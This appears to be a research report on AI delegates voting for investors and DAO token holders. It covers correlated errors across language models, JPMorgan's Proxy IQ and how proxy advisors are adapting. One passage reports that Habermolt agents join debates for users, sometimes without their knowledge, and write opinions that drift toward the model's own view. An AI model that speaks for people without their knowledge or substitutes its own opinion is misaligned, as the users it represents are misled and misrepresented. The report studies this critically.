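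To simulate low turnout, they removed voters whose survey answers suggested little interest in politics, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions, and then let delegates vote for them. They measured how much of the lost consistency the delegates restored:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{C_{\text{with delegates}}-C_{\text{without}}}{1-C_{\text{without}}}$$

If abstentions left the result 80% consistent with the full vote and delegates raised that to 90%, the delegates would have recovered 50% of the loss. Delegates for people with little interest in politics recovered up to 50% more of the loss than delegates for randomly chosen voters. Recovery was about 7% higher under the proportional rules than under the greedy rule.

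The people treated as abstainers in this test had all voted and filled in surveys, which is how the researchers knew what the delegates should have done. People who do neither may want different things, and their delegates would know far less about them. Project preferences mattered most, since consistency dropped by 18.1% when the models didn't have them.

The voting rule also explains much of the result. Under equal shares, cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win no matter who votes. Even with 80% of voters missing and no delegates to replace them, 84% of the winners stayed the same. The rule can tolerate scattered mistakes for the same reason, but it doesn't protect against a model that consistently misreads one group. Qi and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the Aarau study, conclude that such errors remain when the votes are added up.

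Company ballots offer even less protection against delegates' errors. Shareholders mostly vote yes or no on one item at a time, and a minority has no budget to fund its own choice. A fund that splits its votes in proportion to its investors' predicted preferences gets some of that protection, because a few wrong predictions change only a few votes. But a simple majority still decides most items, so an error shared by many delegates can change the result of a close vote.

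### Would delegates give passive investors a voice?

Fulay and colleagues argue for delegates because investors participate so little now. Most don't vote, and the low uptake of policy menus shows that most won't choose a policy either, so fund managers, proxy advisors and activists are left to decide. A delegate could vote on behalf of these investors and might also get them more involved. It could explain its votes, point out the two or three proposals a year that touch on something they care about, and let them correct it.

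*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help citizens express their views instead of speaking for them, because people who leave their decisions to AI may stop following the issues and lose the ability to notice its mistakes. It cites an experiment by Mooers and colleagues in which groups that could delegate their votes to other people did worse than groups where everyone voted or the uninformed abstained, partly because participants struggled to judge whom to trust. An investor would have similar trouble judging a delegate whose votes they never read.

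On Habermolt, a live platform, AI agents interview users, remember their views and join online debates for them, sometimes without the users knowing. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, compared opinions that agents wrote unsupervised with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. The unsupervised opinions in a debate were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745 (1 means identical), compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same words. Agents that had longer notes on their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. The interview group had only 33 opinions, and people who agree to an interview may have more unusual views, but the pattern suggests that an agent without fresh input falls back on the model's own opinion.

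As a remedy, the platform sends each user a weekly email showing the recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. A fund could do the same before a vote, when a correction would still count.

An investor who has never voted has little engagement to lose, so the greater risk is that the fund treats a delegate's guess as the investor's wish. If its delegates back a pay plan, a fund manager could tell critics that its investors approved the plan, although nobody had asked them. Publishing delegates' votes separately from votes that people cast or chose themselves would make that harder.

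People who already vote have more to lose, because a convenient delegate could replace some of their considered votes with predictions. It would be safer for the delegate to vote only if the investor hasn't, and for any instruction from the investor to take priority. Even then, some people would stop voting because they knew the delegate would vote for them.

A trial could measure how many investors would stop voting for themselves. Fulay and colleagues call for pilots with asset managers that track investors' understanding and participation over time. A manager could randomly give some investors a delegate that votes without explanation, some a delegate that explains its votes and invites corrections, and others no delegate. After two voting seasons, it could compare how many in each group still voted for themselves on shares they owned directly, and how many of those with a delegate could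 say how it had voted.

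## Whether voters using similar AI models err together

Two proxy advisors have most of the US market for voting advice. If 200 fund managers each used their own AI tool instead, that would reduce herding only if the tools made their mistakes on different ballot items. If the tools all misread the same pay plan, the managers would make the same voting mistake, just as they do when many voters copy one source.

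Testing whether tools err together requires counting how often they are wrong on the same item. Their rate of agreement doesn't settle the question, because two tools that are each right 90% of the time and err independently still agree on 82% of yes-or-no items, nearly always because both are right. A mistake here means a misread fact or a misapplied policy, so two tools that vote differently because their clients want different things may both be right.

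### What separate tools can share

| Shared element | How it could cause the same mistake | Would another maker's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Two vendors rent one model, which misreads a merger clause for both | Yes, if the other model reads it correctly |
| Training data | Makers train on much of the same public text, and their models learn the same misconception | Only a little |
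| Source documents | Every tool reads the same proxy statement, which leaves out an awkward fact | No |
| Vendor's policy | One vendor applies the same definition of "excessive" pay for all its clients | No |
| Published advice | Tools find the same recommendation online, from an advisor or another AI model, and follow it | No, if that model finds it too |

The first link could be common. Few small and midsize institutions can afford to build their own system, and Estin and colleagues expect many that want AI help to rely on public chatbots. The experiments below mostly gave models a question without letting them search for sources, so they measure the first two links. The other three would add to these on real ballots.

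### When a better shared tool makes the group worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The familiar worry is that a rare shock will make them all fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock, and even if it is more accurate than whatever each user had before.

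In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They go in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate list available to both. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. Under a standard formula for imperfect rankings, a firm's own list might put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared list 60%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

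| | Other firm uses its own list | Other firm uses the shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own list | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared list | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the shared list, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 1.236 each, instead of the 1.241 each they would have got with their own lists. The firm that hires second loses out because it takes the runner-up from a list that may already have misjudged the first choice, while its own list would have given it a separate assessment of the candidates.

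The theorem needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on each list must still be better on average than the second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm before it used a less accurate list. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own lists are, there is a more accurate shared list that both firms will choose even though it leaves them worse off than their own lists would. A far more accurate shared list would help them, since a perfect one always picks the two best candidates.

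Shareholders don't compete for candidates, and one result binds them all, so the condition under which a shared tool worsens a vote is simpler. As with a proxy advisor, the result is worse if the tool is more accurate than each voter but less accurate than their majority would have been without it.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger is smaller than this suggests. People also make the same mistakes as one another, so fully independent decision-makers are an unrealistic alternative. Firms that are free to choose will also look for information their rivals lack, which limits the damage. In one model they discuss, free choice always achieves at least half of the best possible outcome, and usually much more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk in the hiring market it studies. The argument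 that firms will look for information their rivals lack is weaker for voting, because a shareholder who spots a bad merger shares the gain with every other owner, while a firm that spots an overlooked candidate gets to hire that person.

Their third argument is that one shared tool could pool the estimates of many separate tools. In their simulations, the pooled tool did slightly better than the separate ones. But the simulated tools erred independently, unlike real language models.

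### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

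The overlap can be larger in law, which is closer to the work of reading a proxy statement. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

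Some of these shared errors come from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

On a yes-or-no ballot item, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the useful figure is how often they are wrong together. Researchers usually report this as an error correlation, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if two equally accurate models err on exactly the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' majority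 was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent.

Kohli converts the correlation $\rho$ among $n$ models into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

By this measure, the nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above about 2.6. People were not independent either. By Kohli's rough estimate, a panel of ten people was equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task.

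### Three models and 1,000 ballot items

If a company's shares were split equally among three groups of managers, and each group followed a different AI model's recommendation, the majority of the models would decide the vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 questions about which of two AI answers was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

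If two models have the same error rate $e$, a formula set out by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gives the chance that both are wrong:

$$e^2+\rho\,e(1-e)$$

If each voter has an error rate of 8%, the chance that two voters both err is 0.6% if their errors are independent and 4.8% at the measured correlation. The last column of this table combines the 4.8% figure with the majority's measured accuracy.

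| Out of 1,000 items | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 779 | 865 |
| One wrong | 203 | 68 |
| Two wrong | 18 | 29 |
| All three wrong | 0.5 | 38 |
| Majority wrong | 18 | 67 |

The accuracy, the correlation and the majority's score are rough measurements, because each model was wrong on only about 30 of the 400 questions. The column for independent errors contains only calculated values. The equal groups are an assumption, and so is the idea that models would do as well on ballots as on these questions.

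One model alone would get 80 of 1,000 items wrong. Consulting three correlated models would reduce that number by only 13, compared with 62 for three independent models. If a manager's staff reviewed every item on which the models disagreed, and always got it right, they would still miss the items on which all three models agreed on the wrong vote. That would be about one item in 2,000 with independent models and 38 in 1,000 with correlated ones.

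Even this may be optimistic for a whole market. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. Pairwise correlations can therefore understate the chance that all the models are wrong at once.

### Whether a different maker helps

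Buying models from different makers to reduce shared errors has only a small measured benefit. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared 2 to 7 percentage points more of their wrong answers than models from different companies did in the two large comparisons. In Kohli's test, the three most correlated pairs all came from different makers, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 across makers and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family.

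Lowering the correlation between models' errors may do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to extract true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 downloadable models. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates affected the share at least as much as the correlation did.

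Adding a weaker model can make a group's votes more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small downloadable ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the best trio's 93.3%. Kim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a hiring simulation, where employers who used the latest models chose better candidates than employers who used a more varied set. A group of managers would gain most from models that are about equally good and fail on different items, but such models seem hard to find.

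### Whether newer models are more alike

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the fact that accurate models agree more by chance. Hossain and colleagues' figures fit this finding, with an error correlation of 0.20 among five small models and 0.56 among the three leading models.

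Studies of choices with no right answer also suggest that models are becoming more alike. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked models to pick out sentences from texts. The agreement score was 0.056 for two models from 2024, 0.178 for two from 2026, and 0.040 for two human readers. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that different model families' answers to creative tasks have converged over three years. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), later releases from six makers tended to give more conventional answers, although recent Claude models did not follow this trend.

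*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. The error patterns of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated across 62 tasks (a correlation of 0.12), while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. The study measured how far answers drifted from a target, not whether they were right, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

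Models with more correlated errors can still make fewer shared mistakes. By the formula above, two of the small models would both be wrong on 16% of questions, and two of the leading models on about 5%. The leading models share a larger fraction of their mistakes, but they make far fewer mistakes overall. Better models should therefore reduce the total damage on routine ballots.

Contested ballots may be different, because greater capability helps less when the right answer is a matter of judgement. On 300 questions about the safety of AI answers, the same three leading models were right 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority answer was right 68% of the time, so a manager would have done better on average by picking one of the three models at random than by following the majority.

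### Disagreement and random variation

Models that vote differently on average can still make the same mistakes. The four chatbots that Estin and colleagues tested backed companies at very different rates, and Lee and Souther found an even wider gap between Llama and Qwen3 when neither had a guideline. But even if one model opposes management twice as often as another, both may miss the same hidden cost in a merger.

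Variation between runs of one model is even weaker evidence of independence, because every run samples the same model, with the same gaps in knowledge. If a model misreads a clause in 70% of runs, a hundred managers who each ran it once would cast about 70 wrong votes, and adding more managers would make a wrong majority more likely. The managers would appear to disagree even though none of them had information that the others lacked.

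*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured this with 53 students who ran models 50 times on each question, using prompts they wrote themselves. When GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer to a hard science question in at least 80% of runs, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the science questions, it was wrong this consistently for every student who tested it. In Kohli's experiment, making the models' answers more random left the number of independent votes at 2.2, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

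### Whether different instructions restore diversity

Managers and investors would give their AI voting agents different instructions, which could make the votes more varied even if the agents all used the same model. In one version of the delegates that Fulay and colleagues propose, all investors share one model, and the votes differ only because of the preferences each investor has stated.

Such instructions can restore differences in values, but they don't correct a shared misreading. Suppose a proposal has a social return of 1 and a financial return of −1, and investors differ in how they divide a total weight of 1 between the two. Those who give the social return a weight above 0.5 should support the proposal. If these weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, support is 50%. If the model misreads the financial return as −3, only investors with a weight above 0.75 appear to favour the proposal,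 and support falls to 25%. The votes still look diverse, but the quarter of investors with weights between 0.5 and 0.75 are all wrongly recorded as against.

Existing tests of how instructions affect shared errors mostly changed the wording and kept the goal the same. In Kohli's study, rewording the question did not change the number of independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that 21 judges built from several models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so changing the prompt added little independence compared with changing the family. Neither study gave models the conflicting goals that investors have.

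Researchers could separate the two effects by asking each voting agent to list the facts behind its vote, such as the cost of a pay plan or the conditions of a merger. Those facts shouldn't depend on what the client wants. If agents with different instructions list the same wrong cost, they share a mistake, even if they vote differently.

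## AI voting tools in use at asset managers and blockchain organisations

Shared AI errors matter only if managers let AI influence their votes, and few large managers have described how they use it. JPMorgan is the best-documented case. In January 2026, its asset and wealth management division announced in a memo that it would replace proxy advisors in its US voting with an in-house tool called Proxy IQ. Most press coverage relied on that memo, but the voting documents JPMorgan published in April describe a more gradual change, in which outside firms keep a role.

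### What Proxy IQ does

Proxy IQ collects and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to the memo quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) adds that AI helps the firm assess company filings, gather data and summarise research on those meetings. They are equivalent to roughly 30% of the 10,182 meetings at which the firm voted worldwide in 2025.

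During the 2025 voting season, JPMorgan stopped showing its staff the proxy advisors' recommendations. On 1 April 2026, it also stopped using the advisors' research and data on US companies, except where a conflict of interest or a legal restriction requires it to hand over the vote. Its move away from advisors therefore began before the executive order of December 2025.

JPMorgan claimed in the memo to "fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" in US voting. But under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), one or more outside voting services still administer its voting instructions for every company. JPMorgan is building its own voting platform and plans to extend it to submitting votes. Staff may still read third-party research on companies outside the US. An outside service also makes the voting decisions for one group of index strategies,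 and may do so for shares held only by index-tracking portfolios.

### Who decides JPMorgan's votes

Press accounts differ on how much Proxy IQ decides. Torrenzano writes in a Fortune opinion piece, *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (2026), that JPMorgan will "rely solely" on the platform. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* describes it as covering all aspects of US voting. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, by the lawyers Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, cites a Wall Street Journal report that it manages the voting and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. Banking Dive reports only that it helps with decisions.

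JPMorgan's guidelines are better evidence because they set out who is responsible for each step. In each region, an employee called a proxy administrator oversees voting and works with the stewardship team and the portfolio managers. Some rules fix the vote in advance. Staff can depart from these rules, but the administrator has to review their reasons and record the override.

Votes on executive pay, mergers, contested elections, and environmental and social proposals are decided case by case. The administrator either decides based on experience with similar votes or refers the vote to the portfolio managers. A committee may review the managers' recommendation, for example if they disagree or the holding is large. The guidelines don't mention AI in describing this process.

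JPMorgan also has no single view for a machine to apply. In 2025 its portfolio managers disagreed about pay at Goldman Sachs, where the top two executives had each received a retention award of about $80 million. Some managers voted for the pay plan because they thought the chief operating officer might leave, while others voted against it because they saw no such risk with the chief executive. JPMorgan split its votes this way on 2,198 of 100,672 proposals that year, or about 2%.

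According to JPMorgan's documents, people therefore decide the difficult votes, but it is less clear what happens with routine ones. The stewardship team had 31 members at the end of 2025, or more than 3,200 proposals per member. More than 1,000 investment professionals can help, but software could apply a fixed rule to routine proposals without anyone reading the ballot. It is also unclear from the documents whether the AI recommends votes or only summarises the facts. If it recommends votes, staff who no longer see a proxy advisor's recommendation may follow the AI's.

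### Whether JPMorgan's votes changed in 2026

In 2025 JPMorgan voted against management or abstained on 10.5% of proposals. It opposed 15% of management's 10,679 pay proposals and supported 1,271 shareholder proposals. Its US funds had to publish their votes for the year to June 2026 by the end of August, so researchers can compare them with earlier votes. It is still unclear what they would find, and a simple before-and-after count could easily mislead them.

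JPMorgan's staff had already stopped seeing the advisors' recommendations in 2025, so comparing 2026 with 2025 tests only the switch in research. Researchers should compare 2026 with 2024 to measure the effect of dropping the advisors altogether.

The ballots and the market also changed. Randall reports that support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, while the number of proposals fell. JPMorgan's support might rise only because weaker proposals had disappeared. If JPMorgan votes on about 3,000 US pay plans a year and opposes around 15%, chance alone could also change its opposition rate by up to 1.8 percentage points between two years.

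Researchers could instead compare JPMorgan with other managers voting on the same items. *The Accountability Gap* (Gaster, Falada and Weaver, 2026) describes a small comparison of this kind, covering 27 pay plans that shareholders rejected in 2026. Vanguard supported 17 of the 25 it voted on, and Goldman Sachs supported 19 of 24. The sample would be a poor test of Proxy IQ, because a manager that opposed every pay plan would get a perfect score. A fair comparison also needs to include plans that passed.

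It would also help to know whether JPMorgan now agrees with ISS less often. Anyone with access to the ISS database used in Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) could look up ISS's recommendations. Suppose JPMorgan's agreement with ISS on disputed pay plans fell by 12 percentage points after 2024, while agreement among managers that kept ISS fell by 3. The 9-point difference would suggest that ISS's advice had influenced JPMorgan. It wouldn't show that the new votes were better. Nor would it show that AI caused the change, because JPMorgan also added seven people to its stewardship team in 2025.

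### Wells Fargo's platform

Much less is public about Wells Fargo. The law firm Skadden, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the bank dropped ISS and will use a new internal voting platform built on Broadridge's technology. Skadden describes JPMorgan's tools as AI, but not Wells Fargo's. The platform may include Broadridge's tool for extracting facts from proxy statements, or it may mainly route and record votes.

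Skadden also doesn't say who writes the voting rules, whether the platform recommends votes or whether a person approves them. Without those facts, we couldn't tell whether a change in Wells Fargo's 2026 votes came from a new policy, new staff or new software. "Internal" voting systems can also share errors. If Broadridge supplies the same extracted facts to several managers, one misread pay plan could affect them all, even if each applies its own policy.

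### How the advisors are changing their business

ISS and Glass Lewis are both moving away from standard recommendations towards research and analysis that clients can customise, according to Corporate Board Member's *Proxy Advisors Under Renewed Scrutiny*. ISS's benchmark policy used to generally support shareholder proposals on greenhouse gas emissions, diversity, human rights and political contributions, but since 2026 ISS has considered each one case by case, Braswell and colleagues report. Lee and Souther's study showed that case-by-case rules are harder for outsiders to check.

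From 2027, Glass Lewis will replace its house recommendation with several AI-powered "perspectives" matched to clients' investment philosophies and policies. Its existing policies suggest how these might differ. One focused on corporate governance usually supports management on environmental and social issues but backs proposals that strengthen shareholders' rights. A client with a sustainability policy could get the opposite advice on the same climate proposal.

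Braswell and colleagues add that Glass Lewis plans to stop publishing policy guidelines in 2027. Clients might get advice that suits them better, but outsiders would lose the written rules they now use to check that advice. A company that received a negative recommendation would find it harder to tell whether the advisor had misread its pay plan or correctly applied a client's unusual policy.

Proxy advisors are competing with the new providers of automated voting. Glass Lewis says it is increasing its investment in AI, but it describes fully AI-driven services as unproven and favours combining AI with human analysts. Since it sells that combination, buyers should ask for evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than fully AI-driven services.

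### Glass Lewis's questions for buyers of AI tools

*AI and the Fiduciary Test* (Brutian and Beigi, 2026) is Glass Lewis's own guide to judging these systems. Brutian and Beigi are executives at Glass Lewis, which competes with the tools they criticise. In what they call Approach A, AI produces the research and recommendations, and analysts check the results afterwards. In Approach B, governance experts write the rules that the AI must follow, and analysts step in at set points during the process. Brutian and Beigi present Glass Lewis as an example of Approach B.

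They suggest five questions for buyers. Each concerns a real risk, but a vendor could answer them all by describing its process well. The last column of this table adds a test of the results.

| Question for the vendor | Risk it addresses | Test a buyer could run |
|---|---|---|
| What governs the data? | "Independent director" means different things in the UK, Japan and the US | Compare a random sample of extracted facts with the filings |
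| What do the people do? | Busy reviewers tend to accept a machine's answer | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch |
| What does "investment-grade" data mean? | Nobody can trace a disputed fact to its source | Ask for error rates, since a traceable fact can still be wrong |
| What was the AI built to handle? | A system designed for US ballots may misjudge foreign ones | Run it on past ballots from each market |
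| What happens when it reaches its limits? | The system treats a contested merger as routine | Count the cases it should have passed to a person but didn't |

The question about people is the most useful. A manager can truthfully say that a person approves every vote, even if that person approves hundreds an hour. If reviewers caught only 20 of 50 planted mistakes, the manager would know that the reviewers' approval offered little protection. But Approach B needs the same test, because the AI can still apply a sensible rule written by experts to the wrong figure.

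Brutian and Beigi give no error rates for either approach, and they describe parts of Glass Lewis's own system as still being built. Its clearest working example is a climate analysis product launched in April 2026, which assesses companies' climate strategies rather than producing votes for a whole ballot.

Their main example of human judgement is the sale of a medical device company. After shareholders resisted the first offer, the board invited rival bids from 21 possible buyers. It received none, and the original buyer raised its price by about 10%. The board took this as proof that the deal was the best available. Glass Lewis disagreed because the original buyer could see any rival's full proposal within a business day of the bidding period's end, and then had four days to respond. Those terms gave rivals little reason to spend money on a bid.

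That analysis of the deal is persuasive. Brutian and Beigi conclude that an AI extraction pipeline couldn't have produced it, but they report no test of this. The two deadlines were terms of the deal, and a model that read them could analyse their effect on other bidders. A buyer of AI voting tools could give several of them the documents from past mergers, some with fair bidding rules and some with unfair ones, and see whether they tell the two apart.

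The guide also relies on the law more than it should. It cites a speech by Daly, which has no legal force, to support the view that US regulators expect more than a review of AI output. It also quotes the European Union's oversight rules for high-risk AI without explaining why a proxy voting tool would count as high-risk.

The five questions also leave out some important risks. They don't cover whether the vendor earns money from the companies it evaluates, even though Glass Lewis now sells consulting to companies. They also don't cover which underlying model the vendor uses, whether competitors use the same one, or how the vendor's recommendations change when the model is updated. A manager that relied only on this guide could buy two well-governed tools that make the same mistakes because they use the same model.

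### AI delegates in blockchain organisations

A DAO seems a natural place for AI delegates, because software can hold tokens and vote directly. Token holders can often assign their voting power to another account, much as shareholders appoint a proxy, and either a person or a program can control that account. The blockchain records how the account voted but not what controls it, so nobody can count the votes cast by AI delegates from the voting record unless the delegates' operators identify them. The agent that Capponi and colleagues tested on past proposals did not cast any actual DAO votes.

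An AI delegate's power depends heavily on turnout. Suppose it holds 3% of a DAO's tokens. If turnout is 10% of all tokens, including the delegate's, it casts 30% of the votes. At a company with 75% turnout, a 3% stake would account for 4% of the votes. An error that would hardly matter at the company could therefore decide a vote in a DAO with low turnout.

Large token holders can reduce a delegate's power. Capponi and colleagues' agent tended to side with small holders in contested votes. A delegate that does this could represent most of a DAO's members well and still lose to a few large accounts. Counting members' votes would make the delegate look influential even though it hadn't changed the result, which depends on the number of tokens.

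Token holders' power to override a delegate also varies. They can usually withdraw their voting power at any time, but many DAOs fix each account's power when a vote opens. If the delegate then misreads the proposal, withdrawing that power won't affect the vote. Some voting systems let a token holder replace the delegate's vote by voting directly. This is safer for people who check only occasionally, but it helps little if nobody tells them how the delegate intends to vote.

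Mistakes can take effect quickly, because some DAOs let code carry out a successful proposal, such as a payment from the treasury. Many impose a waiting period first to give members time to react. At a company, directors and managers carry out most decisions, and votes on matters such as executive pay are often only advisory. DAO members may also vote on routine spending that a company's board would handle. A delegate's success on frequent, lopsided DAO votes is therefore weak evidence of how it would vote on a merger.

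Votes are easier for researchers to study in DAOs than at funds, because anyone can see an account's votes and voting power without the chain of banks and brokers that separates a fund's investors from the count. But a public vote doesn't show whose wishes the delegate was following. Researchers could confirm that only if the delegate's operator published the instructions and the token holders confirmed them.

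### What the operators don't publish

None of these operators publishes enough for an outsider to judge how well its AI votes. Some of the necessary information is public, but the parts about the AI are missing.

| What an outsider needs | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy given to the model | JPMorgan's voting guidelines; Glass Lewis's guidelines until 2027 | The instructions that the AI receives |
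| Override rate | JPMorgan's internal records of departures from its fixed rules | How often staff reject the AI's answer |
| Error log | General descriptions of quality checks | Which facts the AI misread and which votes that affected |
| Votes by item | US funds' published votes; many DAO votes | The AI's output for each item, next to the final vote |

The guidelines for JPMorgan's staff are a good start, but a model might receive a shortened version or extra instructions. An outsider also needs to know how often the AI makes mistakes, which JPMorgan's overrides don't measure. JPMorgan records an override when the AI correctly applies a fixed rule but a portfolio manager decides the company deserves an exception, and it records none when the AI misapplies the rule and nobody notices.

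Without an error log, even the right override rate wouldn't show how many of the AI's mistakes staff missed. Suppose staff change 20 of 1,000 AI recommendations, and all 20 were wrong. The override rate is 2% whether the AI made only those 20 mistakes or made 50 and 30 wrong votes went through. To estimate how many mistakes staff missed, the manager would have to recheck a random sample of the recommendations they accepted.

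JPMorgan's record-keeping rules cover documents that its personnel create in reaching a decision. They don't mention the output of an AI model, which may be the only record of the reason for a routine vote. Storing that output would cost little, and an auditor could then compare it with the filing and the final vote.

Operators have one good reason not to publish everything immediately. A company that knew the model's exact instructions could rewrite its proxy statement until the model approved it. A manager could avoid this by giving the instructions to an auditor during the voting season and publishing them afterwards, along with the errors found. Investors would then see how the model had voted and why, though companies would still learn something about next year's model.
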